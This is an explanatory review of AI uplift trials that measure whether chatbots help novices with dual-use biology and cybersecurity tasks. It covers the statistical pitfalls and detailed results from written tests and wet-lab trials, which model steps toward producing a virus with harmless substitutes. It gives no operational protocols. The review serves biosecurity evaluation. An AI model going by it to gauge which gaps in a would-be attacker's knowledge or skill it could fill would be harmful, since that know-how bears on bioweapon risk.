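# Measuring how much AI helps people with dual-use technical tasks, by what they know and can do

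## What is an uplift study, and what does it measure?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance on a task when they have access to an AI model. Most are randomised controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. Many cover ordinary work such as programming, customer service or legal services. Others cover dual-use tasks, which are technical tasks that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. Most of these tasks are in biology and cybersecurity. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may need some of the same laboratory techniques, and people who defend a computer network look for the same flaws as people who break into it.

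Developers and governments want the results of uplift studies because many safety rules refer to how a model helps its users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, places a model in the second of three tiers of chemical and biological risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the same people could have got without the model. The usual tests of models don't measure this because they don't involve people using the model.

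### Test scores and what users achieve

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone and a program marks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared models' results on their own with the results of people using them. Doctors wrote ten short medical scenarios, and the researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to name conditions that might explain a scenario and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the full text, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who could use any other method (mostly internet search and their own knowledge), did better than the people with the models.

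The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out part of the scenario, so the model had less information than in the solo test. Across all the conversations, the models still mentioned a relevant condition about 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Users had to choose from an average of slightly more than two suggestions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so these percentages don't indicate how current models would perform.

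The same mismatch appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from a standard benchmark into conversations between users and two models, and found that the accuracy of the AI alone did not predict the accuracy of users working with it. Users can do better than a benchmark score suggests as well as worse. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) argued that a person may get better information out of a model than a fixed list of questions would, because they can reword a question, correct a mistake and follow up.

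Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, does involve people, but it leaves out the comparison with what people can do without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that such exercises end when the harmful content appears, and that few check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Early government work also lacked this comparison. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that models might help novices with a limited number of cyberattack tasks. It added that this finding was based on expert judgement and that it had not measured how people did unaided.

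### The control group and the AI group

An uplift study compares groups because the same person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model. Researchers assign each participant at random to an AI group, which has the model, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else that affects the result, including patience, intelligence and things the researchers never thought to measure. If the groups are large enough and the AI group does better, the model is the likely reason. If participants chose for themselves whether to use the model, the keener or more computer-literate ones might be more likely to use it, so their success would be weak evidence that the model helped.

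Control participants usually keep ordinary internet access. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, describes this as a comparison with a "status quo" such as an internet search. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biology experts and 50 students wrote answers to research questions. Half of the experts and half of the students had only the internet, and the rest also had the model GPT-4. Expert graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced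 gaps of that size.

Measured uplift depends on what counts as the status quo, since the same model will look more useful compared with a library catalogue than with a good search engine. OpenAI's framework compares models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. This comparison is harder to make in a trial run today. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that control participants may have commercial AI tools at home and use them after hours. This contamination normally makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

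The AI group has a similar problem, since some people in it may hardly use the model. Comparing the two groups then measures the effect of *offering* the model, called the intention-to-treat effect. The effect among those who use it may be larger and needs a separate calculation. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If it scores as well as the AI group, participants may just be passing on its answers.

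### Who means what by "uplift"

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four of them use it. The broadest definition, from RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), covers any increase in human performance from access to AI, harmless or not. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 definition is much narrower and concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in real life. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For example, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section headed "Virology protocol uplift trial". The 2026 paper criticises Anthropic for not defining a method.

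OpenAI seems to have used "uplift" in more than one sense. Its 2024 study reported uplift as a difference between human groups, and its governance framework uses the word for help that a model gives to small organisations. The comparison needs correcting because it describes the company as rarely using the term, and then for changes in performance between one version of a model and the next.

These differences matter when comparing results. A finding of "uplift" might mean that office workers wrote faster under RAND's definition, but under the AI Safety Institute's it would mean that a model had made an attack easier.

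Another problem with all the definitions is that "uplift" presumes an improvement, though it is best read as a quantity that can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends "treatment effect" instead, because a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, keep the usual label but call it "a misnomer", since some studies find no gain. The medical trial is one such study. The AI Safety Institute had already noted in 2024 that models are often wrong and may leave a novice worse off than before.

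### How large is the effect?

Suppose 10% of the control group and 30% of the AI group complete a task. There are three common ways to express this difference, and they give very different-looking numbers.

- The *percentage-point difference* subtracts one rate from the other: 30 − 10 = 20 points.
- The *risk ratio* divides them: 30 ÷ 10 = 3. People with the model were three times as likely to succeed. ("Risk" is a medical habit and here just means the chance of success.)
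- The *odds ratio* divides odds instead of rates. Odds are the chance of success over the chance of failure, so 10/90, or about 0.11, for the control group and 30/70, or about 0.43, for the AI group. The ratio is about 3.9.

Neither a difference in success rates nor a risk ratio is enough on its own. A difference of 20 points could be a rise from 10% to 30% or from 70% to 90%. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices gained 18 points on the easiest of three cybersecurity challenges. To interpret that gain, a reader also needs to know how many novices succeeded without help. A risk ratio doesn't show how many points the success rate rose. It is 3 for a rise from 10% to 30% and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

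Odds ratios are the easiest to misread, because people mistake them for risk ratios. Bean and colleagues found that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had. If a third of the model users had succeeded, the control group's success rate would be about 47%, which is only 1.4 times as high. The two ratios are close only when success is rare in both groups.

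Vaccaro and colleagues want the field's main measure to be the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, which they note Anthropic has also used. They argue that the ratio is easy to understand and allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently, but such comparisons work only if the scores have a true zero. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 gives a ratio of 2, but if the scale is relabeled 0 to 9, the same rise is from 1 to 3 and gives a ratio of 3. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. They may be right, but the result can also be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, a control group of 20 people will have no successes about 36% of the time.

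Studies report a range along with the estimate because chance affects the result. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of a trial, would capture the true effect 95% of the time. In the invented example, with 20 people in each group, the interval around the 20-point difference runs from roughly −4 to 44 points, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit. With 200 in each group, it narrows to about 12 to 28. No effect corresponds to a difference of 0, or to a value of 1 for either ratio. In the medical trial, the interval around the odds ratio of 1.76 was 1.45 to 2.13, entirely above 1.

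Some researchers report a *credible interval* instead. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a stated range of beliefs about the effect (the prior) and revises it using the data. A 95% credible interval contains the true effect with 95% probability, given the prior and the statistical model. Most people mistakenly think a confidence interval means this too. A credible interval is easier to interpret, but in a small trial it depends heavily on the prior.

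*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 20 in each group, the chance is roughly one in three, so a finding of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Small trials are common. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and the median number of participants was 110. OpenAI stated that its 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

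How much statistical power a study needs depends on whether it would be worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* focuses more on avoiding false findings in a young field, and sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims. That threshold would cut the power of the trial with 62 people in each group from 80% to about 50%.

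### Knowledge, skill and reasoning

These figures are all group averages, and an average near zero can hide large gains for some people and losses for others. A trait that changes the size of the uplift, such as prior experience, is called a moderator. Another plausible moderator is which knowledge or skills a person lacks before using AI.

Someone who wants to bake a loaf of bread may not know the ingredients, the quantities or the order of the steps. This is a knowledge gap, a lack of facts, concepts or written procedures, and a recipe closes it. A second person has the recipe but has never kneaded dough and can't tell by touch when to stop. This is a skill gap, a lack of practised ability. Much of what this person lacks is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or by watching someone else. A third person has both the recipe and the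 skill, but the loaf keeps coming out dense. The yeast may be old, the kitchen cold or the rising time too short. If the baker can't work out which it is, or tell whether the advice they get is right, they have a reasoning gap.

A chatbot can supply a recipe in seconds. It can also describe how dough should feel, but a description is a poor substitute for having felt it. It may be very useful for working out why a loaf came out dense, if the baker reports the right symptoms and recognises a good answer. Many users in the medical trial went wrong at those steps. The AI Safety Institute saw this kind of coaching and troubleshooting as the main advantage of chatbots over web search.

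Real tasks mix the three. Even following an instruction to let dough rise until it has doubled takes some knowledge, a practised eye and a judgement about what to do if it hasn't. The type of test determines which gaps a study can detect. A written plan can show that a participant has found the right procedure, but not whether they could carry it out. For this reason, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, separate knowledge-based uplift from what they call "real uplift". Real uplift occurs when an AI system improves an untrained person's practical skills enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently.

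Even a trial of practical performance may not show which gap the model filled. In the cybersecurity trial, Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices on the first questions of each challenge, and attributed this to "some combination of foundational skills and motivation". Motivation is not one of the three gaps, and a beginner who would otherwise have given up may gain more from the model's encouragement than from the information it provides.

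## How much does AI help people who lack the knowledge?

A test taken entirely on a computer comes closest to isolating a knowledge gap, because nobody has to carry out a procedure by hand. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer ("in silico"). Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants counted as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

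Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, mostly in subjects such as English, film, communications and psychology. Over two months they took six tests of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between answering with AI and without it, so each person served as their own comparison, though on different questions. The other 47 had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to work with or without AI on longer coding tasks, typically one each.

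People working with AI could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025. They could also use a Google tool that writes research reports from web sources. Control participants had ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off. The time limits were generous, at 90 minutes for most questions, six hours for the longest written ones and 13 hours for the longest coding task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

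### Scores on the tests

The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows average scores as percentages, with empty cells where Zhang and colleagues give no figure in their text.

| Test | Control group | AI group | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
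| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | | 42.2 | | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | | 27.8 | | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design task | 16.7 | 77.8 | | |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | | |

The low scores on the first three tests are partly due to the marking. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant scores only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. This rule also exaggerates the ratio between groups' scores. Suppose a question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 60% of the time will get the whole question right about 5% of the time (0.6⁶), while someone who judges each correctly 80% of the time will get it right about 26% of the time. These results are close to the control and AI scores on the virology test,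 so a fivefold difference in scores may reflect a much smaller difference in how well people judged the individual statements.

The AI group was still closer to the correct answer on all three tests at every half-hour checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues measured closeness by counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer, which gives credit for being nearly right.

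With extra time, the control group's scores stayed mostly flat, while the AI group's improved on most tests. This is evidence that AI did more than save people time searching. Some control participants found relevant sources but lacked the knowledge, including the vocabulary, to use them. One wrote that the material on a pathogen question was far too complex to understand, and that an AI model could have simplified the terms. Another watched a whole video course to learn how a standard piece of software worked.

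The AI group did significantly better on two of the three coding tasks in ABC-Bench, but nobody in either group scored on the third.

### Four times more accurate?

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, but their results section shows that this number is an odds ratio. They estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high, an increase of about 12 percentage points.

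The figures are consistent, since multiplying the odds at a 5% success rate by 4.16 gives the odds for a success rate of 18%. The odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If the control group's true success rate were exactly 5%, that interval would put the AI group's rate between about 12% and 27%.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeats the mistake by saying that assisted novices were roughly four times more accurate. The error is fairly small at these low success rates, but it would be much larger for the DNA design task, where the AI group's score was 4.7 times the control group's and the odds ratio would be about 17.

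Some of the results also depend on very few people. Fifteen people took that task. If each person either passed or failed, the averages are consistent with seven of the nine people with AI passing and one of the six without. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. If one more person in the AI group had failed, the figure would be about 12%, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

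### The task where AI made no difference

Long-Form Virology was the longest task, a design problem in six parts. The AI group averaged 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before starting, everyone had two hours to study a published paper describing the method the task was based on, so nobody had to identify the method or find a source on it. Zhang and colleagues think this made the task an exercise in interpreting a paper instead of searching the literature. Scale Labs likewise suggests that providing the paper reduced the benefit of AI.

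This explanation fits the notes of one control participant, who wrote that AI seemed less necessary than on other tasks because there was little information to find or summarise. When the researchers tested models alone without the paper, the models consistently found and cited the right literature. If the researchers had not given participants the paper, people in the AI group could probably have got the method from a model, while control participants would have had to find it themselves.

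People who had the paper showed no gain from AI, which suggests that on other tasks, much of the uplift came from supplying missing knowledge. If AI had mainly helped people reason about the problem, it should still have helped once they had the paper. People from the same STEM group did gain on two of the other coding tasks, so the kind of participant doesn't explain the result.

Two problems with how the task was run suggest other explanations. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' prompt, so they marked people on only seven of the ten criteria for the sixth part. Both groups worked from the same incomplete prompt, so the omission could have hidden a benefit only if AI would have been especially useful for the missing section. It also doesn't explain the results on the other five parts. The omission matters more for comparisons with models alone,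 which the researchers marked on all ten criteria.

The other problem was refusals. Two of the four models that the researchers tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero, which lowered the average for models alone. Refusals may also have left some people in the AI group without help, although they could switch to another model, and few participants across the study mentioned difficulty with safeguards.

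Chance is harder to rule out, because this task also had only 15 participants. With seven or eight people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large, at least about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or moderate harm. The results for the separate parts don't settle the question either, since the AI group did better on the fourth part and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth.

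The knowledge explanation is the most plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different tasks. A direct test would be to give the paper to a random half of each group. If AI mainly fills a knowledge gap, the uplift should be large among people without the paper and small among people with it.

### Why models often did better alone

On most tests, the best model scored higher on its own than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI would have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that o3, one of the models available to the novices, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

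Users of the medical chatbots described earlier also did worse than the models alone, often because they left out part of the case. That is less likely here, since participants could paste in the full question from a document. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people relied on the models too little, and report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Around 83% of assisted participants tried to check what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. One described getting opposite answers from two models about a step in a virology question, and went to other sources to settle it. Checking is sensible, but a person who lacks the knowledge to answer a question is also badly placed to judge between two answers.

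This makes the study a weak guide to the most help the models could have given. Getting that help out of a model is called elicitation, and these users mostly fell short of it. But part of the gap arises because the study compared them with the best model, which the researchers could identify only after marking the answers. Participants had to choose a model without knowing the scores. The average model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 41.1% on the pathogen test, almost the same as the assisted novices' 41.3%.

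The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may be especially valuable on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The novices' score is also consistent with five right answers out of 18. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 51%, which includes the best model's score.

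Newer models have raised the score that a novice could get by copying a model's answers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models, which anyone can download, on recent versions of several of the same tests. The models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, compared with an expert reference of 31%, and between 43.2% and 59.3% on the molecular biology test, compared with 33%. A novice who passed on the weakest model's answers would now beat both the assisted novices of 2025 and the experts. The test versions differ somewhat, and Reflection AI cautions that such scores don't measure how much a model improves a user's performance in experiments.

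### What the models helped with

Participants mostly used the models to look things up (about 94%) and to ask for a direct answer to the question (80%). (These percentages match counts out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so some people were probably counted once for each test they took.) When asked what had been most useful, participants most often chose explanations of concepts (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose detecting errors.

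Zhang and colleagues analyzed the participants' written notes and reached a different conclusion, that error correction may explain the improvement better than explanations or information do. They had AI models label what each note contained, without telling the models which group it came from, and estimated how access to AI changed the frequency of each label. Notes that described correcting a major mistake became more common by 37 percentage points, and notes that listed sources by 16 points. The frequency of notes containing people's own explanations or research did not change significantly.

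If they are right, AI helped with judgement as well as knowledge, but the evidence is thin. The analysis estimates how AI changed what people wrote, but doesn't show that the people who corrected more mistakes got more answers right. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 67 points. In the raw counts, 17% of the AI group and 10% of the control group corrected a major mistake at least once.

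The researchers warn against using these counts to compare the groups, because the counts aren't adjusted for who answered which questions. Even so, some of the differences between the raw counts and the adjusted estimates are hard to explain. The adjusted estimate is that AI made notes about feeling overwhelmed more common by 40 points, but in the raw counts such notes came from 10% of the AI group and 21% of the control group. Because the results depend so much on the method, the participants' own account of what helped deserves at least as much weight.

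Participants were overconfident with or without AI. Among answers that people said they were 100% sure of, about 45% were right in the AI group and 35% in the control group, so by this measure the AI group had a better sense of when it was right. But the AI group's confidence ratings also clustered near the maximum, while the control group's were more spread out. A person using AI could therefore give more wrong answers with complete certainty than they would have without it.

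### Did novices beat the experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests. AI-assisted novices outscored the experts on three, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test (32.5% against 25.3%).

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes per question on these three tests. The extra time can't fully explain the scores of novices with AI, because control participants had it too and scored only 5.1% on the virology test. But experts would probably gain more than novices from another hour of searching, so they might have scored higher with the novices' time limit.

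According to Reflection AI, the reference scores for the pathogen and molecular biology tests come from experts who answered questions matched to their own fields, while the novices had no field to match. This favoured the experts, which makes the novices' results more impressive, but it also means the two groups didn't answer the same questions.

None of the differences from experts is statistically secure. The virology test had 60 questions. Even if the AI group gave two answers to every question, the 95% confidence interval around its score would run from about 20% to 36%, which includes the experts' 22%. The interval for the molecular biology test would also include the experts' score, and on the pathogen test the experts' score would fall at the edge of the interval. The true uncertainty is larger, because these calculations treat every answer as independent although the same ten people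 answered all the questions, and because the experts' scores have their own margin of error.

Those ten were also unusual novices. Most of the people who answered written questions were paid staff working on site, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating or prompting AI models. Someone new to AI might have benefited less from it. Some participants also weren't complete beginners in biology. One of the ten was taking a master's degree in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience, and a participant mentioned past laboratory work in notes on LAB-Bench.

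These ten people alternated between AI and control in a fixed order, rather than being assigned at random for each question. Alternation balances ability well, since the same people appear in both conditions, but something learned with AI on one question could help with the next question without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. Other features could make it look larger. Participants knew when they had AI, and they could stop once they felt they were making no further progress. They were paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, so a control participant who expected to fail had little reason to persist.

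These weaknesses cast more doubt on whether novices with AI outperformed experts than on whether AI helped the novices. The AI and control groups differed by 23 percentage points on the virology test and 31 on the pathogen test. These gaps are too large to be due to chance alone, and modest biases would not remove them. The evidence supports the claim that people with little biology training, using 2025 models and taking several times as long, scored about as well as experts working without AI. The study didn't include experts with AI, who might have done better than either group. As *From Protocol to Pipette* notes, the tests cover knowledge retrieval, reasoning and protocol design, whereas much of an expert's advantage in a laboratory comes from practised technique.

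## Does AI help people who lack laboratory skill?

Researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory and examine what they produce to find out whether AI can make up for a lack of practised technique. Few have done so. Such trials take months to plan and run, and people who have never used the equipment need supervision. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory appeared in December 2025, think the trials are worth the effort because a lack of skill often holds back untrained people attempting biology more than a lack of knowledge does.

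### A pilot with ten people

Ten employees of the laboratory took part, none of whom had done hands-on biology before. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Both groups attempted bacterial transformation and protein expression, a common procedure, with equipment and materials supplied. The procedure took three days, each day's work depended on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try again.

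On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the totals were four with AI and three without. (The paper's text reports only one extra finisher in the control group on the second attempt, but its results table shows two.) Finishing did not always yield the intended protein. The researchers tested the samples and confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

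These numbers are too small to show an effect. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this much better on the first attempt about a quarter of the time, and it would do better on confirmed products half the time.

The pilot is also a poor guide to what people can do alone, because staff helped participants who got stuck. Experts gave brief guidance before a second attempt and sometimes helped participants write another prompt. This help probably narrowed the gap between the groups, since it gave control participants advice they were not meant to have. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people without AI could mostly manage the task, which left little room for AI to improve on their results, but added that the staff's help makes this conclusion uncertain.

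The researchers learned more from watching how the AI's help went wrong. In an early version of the study, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice. It often confused them by telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Someone who had used the machine before would have ignored the advice. Switching to o1, with typed questions, seemed to solve this problem, but participants then complained that reading its long answers slowed them down.

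### A trial with 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A METR researcher who helped lead the trial explained that nobody knew whether models' high scores on biology tests meant that a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

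The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects, so many probably knew more biology than the English and film graduates who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests. This makes the trial a better test of a skill gap than one with complete beginners would have been, though it still doesn't fully separate a lack of skill from a lack of knowledge.

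Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. They had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main measure was success at the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants did these as separate exercises, so even someone who passed all three had not completed the whole process from start to finish.

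All participants took a four-hour lesson in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off. The 76 people in the control group could use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group could ask another person for advice. In exit surveys, four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

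The instructions gave the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus on top of their hourly pay for completing the study. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the conditions as deliberately very challenging.

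Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers with no other role in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together before passing them on. Success also depended on whether laboratory measurements met set thresholds, which left little room for an assessor's opinion.

### The main result and the cell culture result

| Outcome | Control group | AI group |
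|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 68.8% (53 of 77) |
| Cell culture, participants with full attendance | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) |

Very few participants in either group completed all three core tasks. The control group did slightly better, but two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power than planned.

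AI seems most likely to have helped with cell culture. Among all participants, the difference was 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 29. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, Hong and colleagues found a difference of 17 points, which they report as statistically significant.

That label needs some caution because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for differences in AI's favour. A two-sided test would put the result right at the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers didn't adjust for testing several tasks. People who keep attending may also differ between the groups in ways that random assignment can't correct. But 64 people stayed in each group, and only two people in each group succeeded at cell culture without full attendance. The people left out mostly had little chance of success with or without AI, so the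 second analysis is less suspect than such comparisons often are.

The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Together, these results suggest that AI probably helped somewhat with this task. They don't show that it helped more with cell culture than with the other tasks, because so few people completed the others that the study could easily have missed a similar benefit.

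It is still surprising that the clearest sign of help came from cell culture. Someone who expects chatbots to supply facts but not technique would have predicted the opposite. Cell culture calls for sterile handling and for judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and both are standard examples of tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues say that control participants did better than expected on it, which challenges the idea that people need a mentor to learn such things. (The expectation can't have been very firm, as their own planning calculation assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed, close to the actual 55%.)

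The models may have coached participants in technique, or they may have given clear instructions and participants then learned the technique by practising. The conversations fit the second explanation somewhat better, since participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. If so, AI helped by supplying missing knowledge, even though the task also required skill.

### Getting further without finishing

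A participant who almost completes a task gets the same score as one who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22, all except the last step of molecular cloning, which was the step that counted as success.

The 22 steps depend on each other, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Anyone who gets far into a task has completed all the earlier steps, so a small lead at the beginning can show up again at every later stage. Hong and colleagues therefore estimated, for each task, whether people with AI tended to reach a later step. The probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is suggestive, as is their pooled estimate of a roughly 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, though its credible interval included no gain. Before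 the trial, they had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group did better on these for every task except virus production, where it did slightly worse.

Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even when people don't finish, because those who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible for someone who has more than eight weeks, but it depends on why people stopped. If they ran out of time, reaching the later steps sooner is valuable. If they lacked an ability that the last steps require, AI may only have helped them reach sooner the steps they still couldn't complete.

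Participants' views give some support to the idea that demonstration matters. Asked which resources had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than a written exchange does. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since participants could split their votes among several models while YouTube had no close rival. The AI group also spent more time with the models than with any single website. Even so, YouTube's ranking suggests that text does not easily replace demonstration.

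YouTube was popular with participants, and both groups could watch as many videos as they wanted, so the trial measured what AI adds for people who already have free demonstrations of most basic techniques. A chatbot might look much more useful if it were compared with a textbook instead.

Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work probably doesn't fully explain the AI group's disappointment. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, although a photograph is one of the few ways to show a chatbot lab work.

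### Was a lack of skill the obstacle?

The main result doesn't show that beginners failed because they lacked skill, or that AI could not supply it. Participants had to work out what to do before they could do it, so either a wrong plan or poor technique could have caused them to fail.

Molecular cloning shows the difference most clearly. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do on a computer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often got these choices wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

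In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND later read the AI group's conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Of those 56, 12 (about 21%) succeeded at the hands-on work. Most of the group seemed to have planned correctly and then failed in the laboratory.

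But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Including the correct pieces didn't show that they knew which ones they needed, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task (AI group) | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
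| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. If 12 of them succeeded, counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on work from 21% to 41%. The number of successes is the same, but people with an unworkable plan no longer count as failures of technique.

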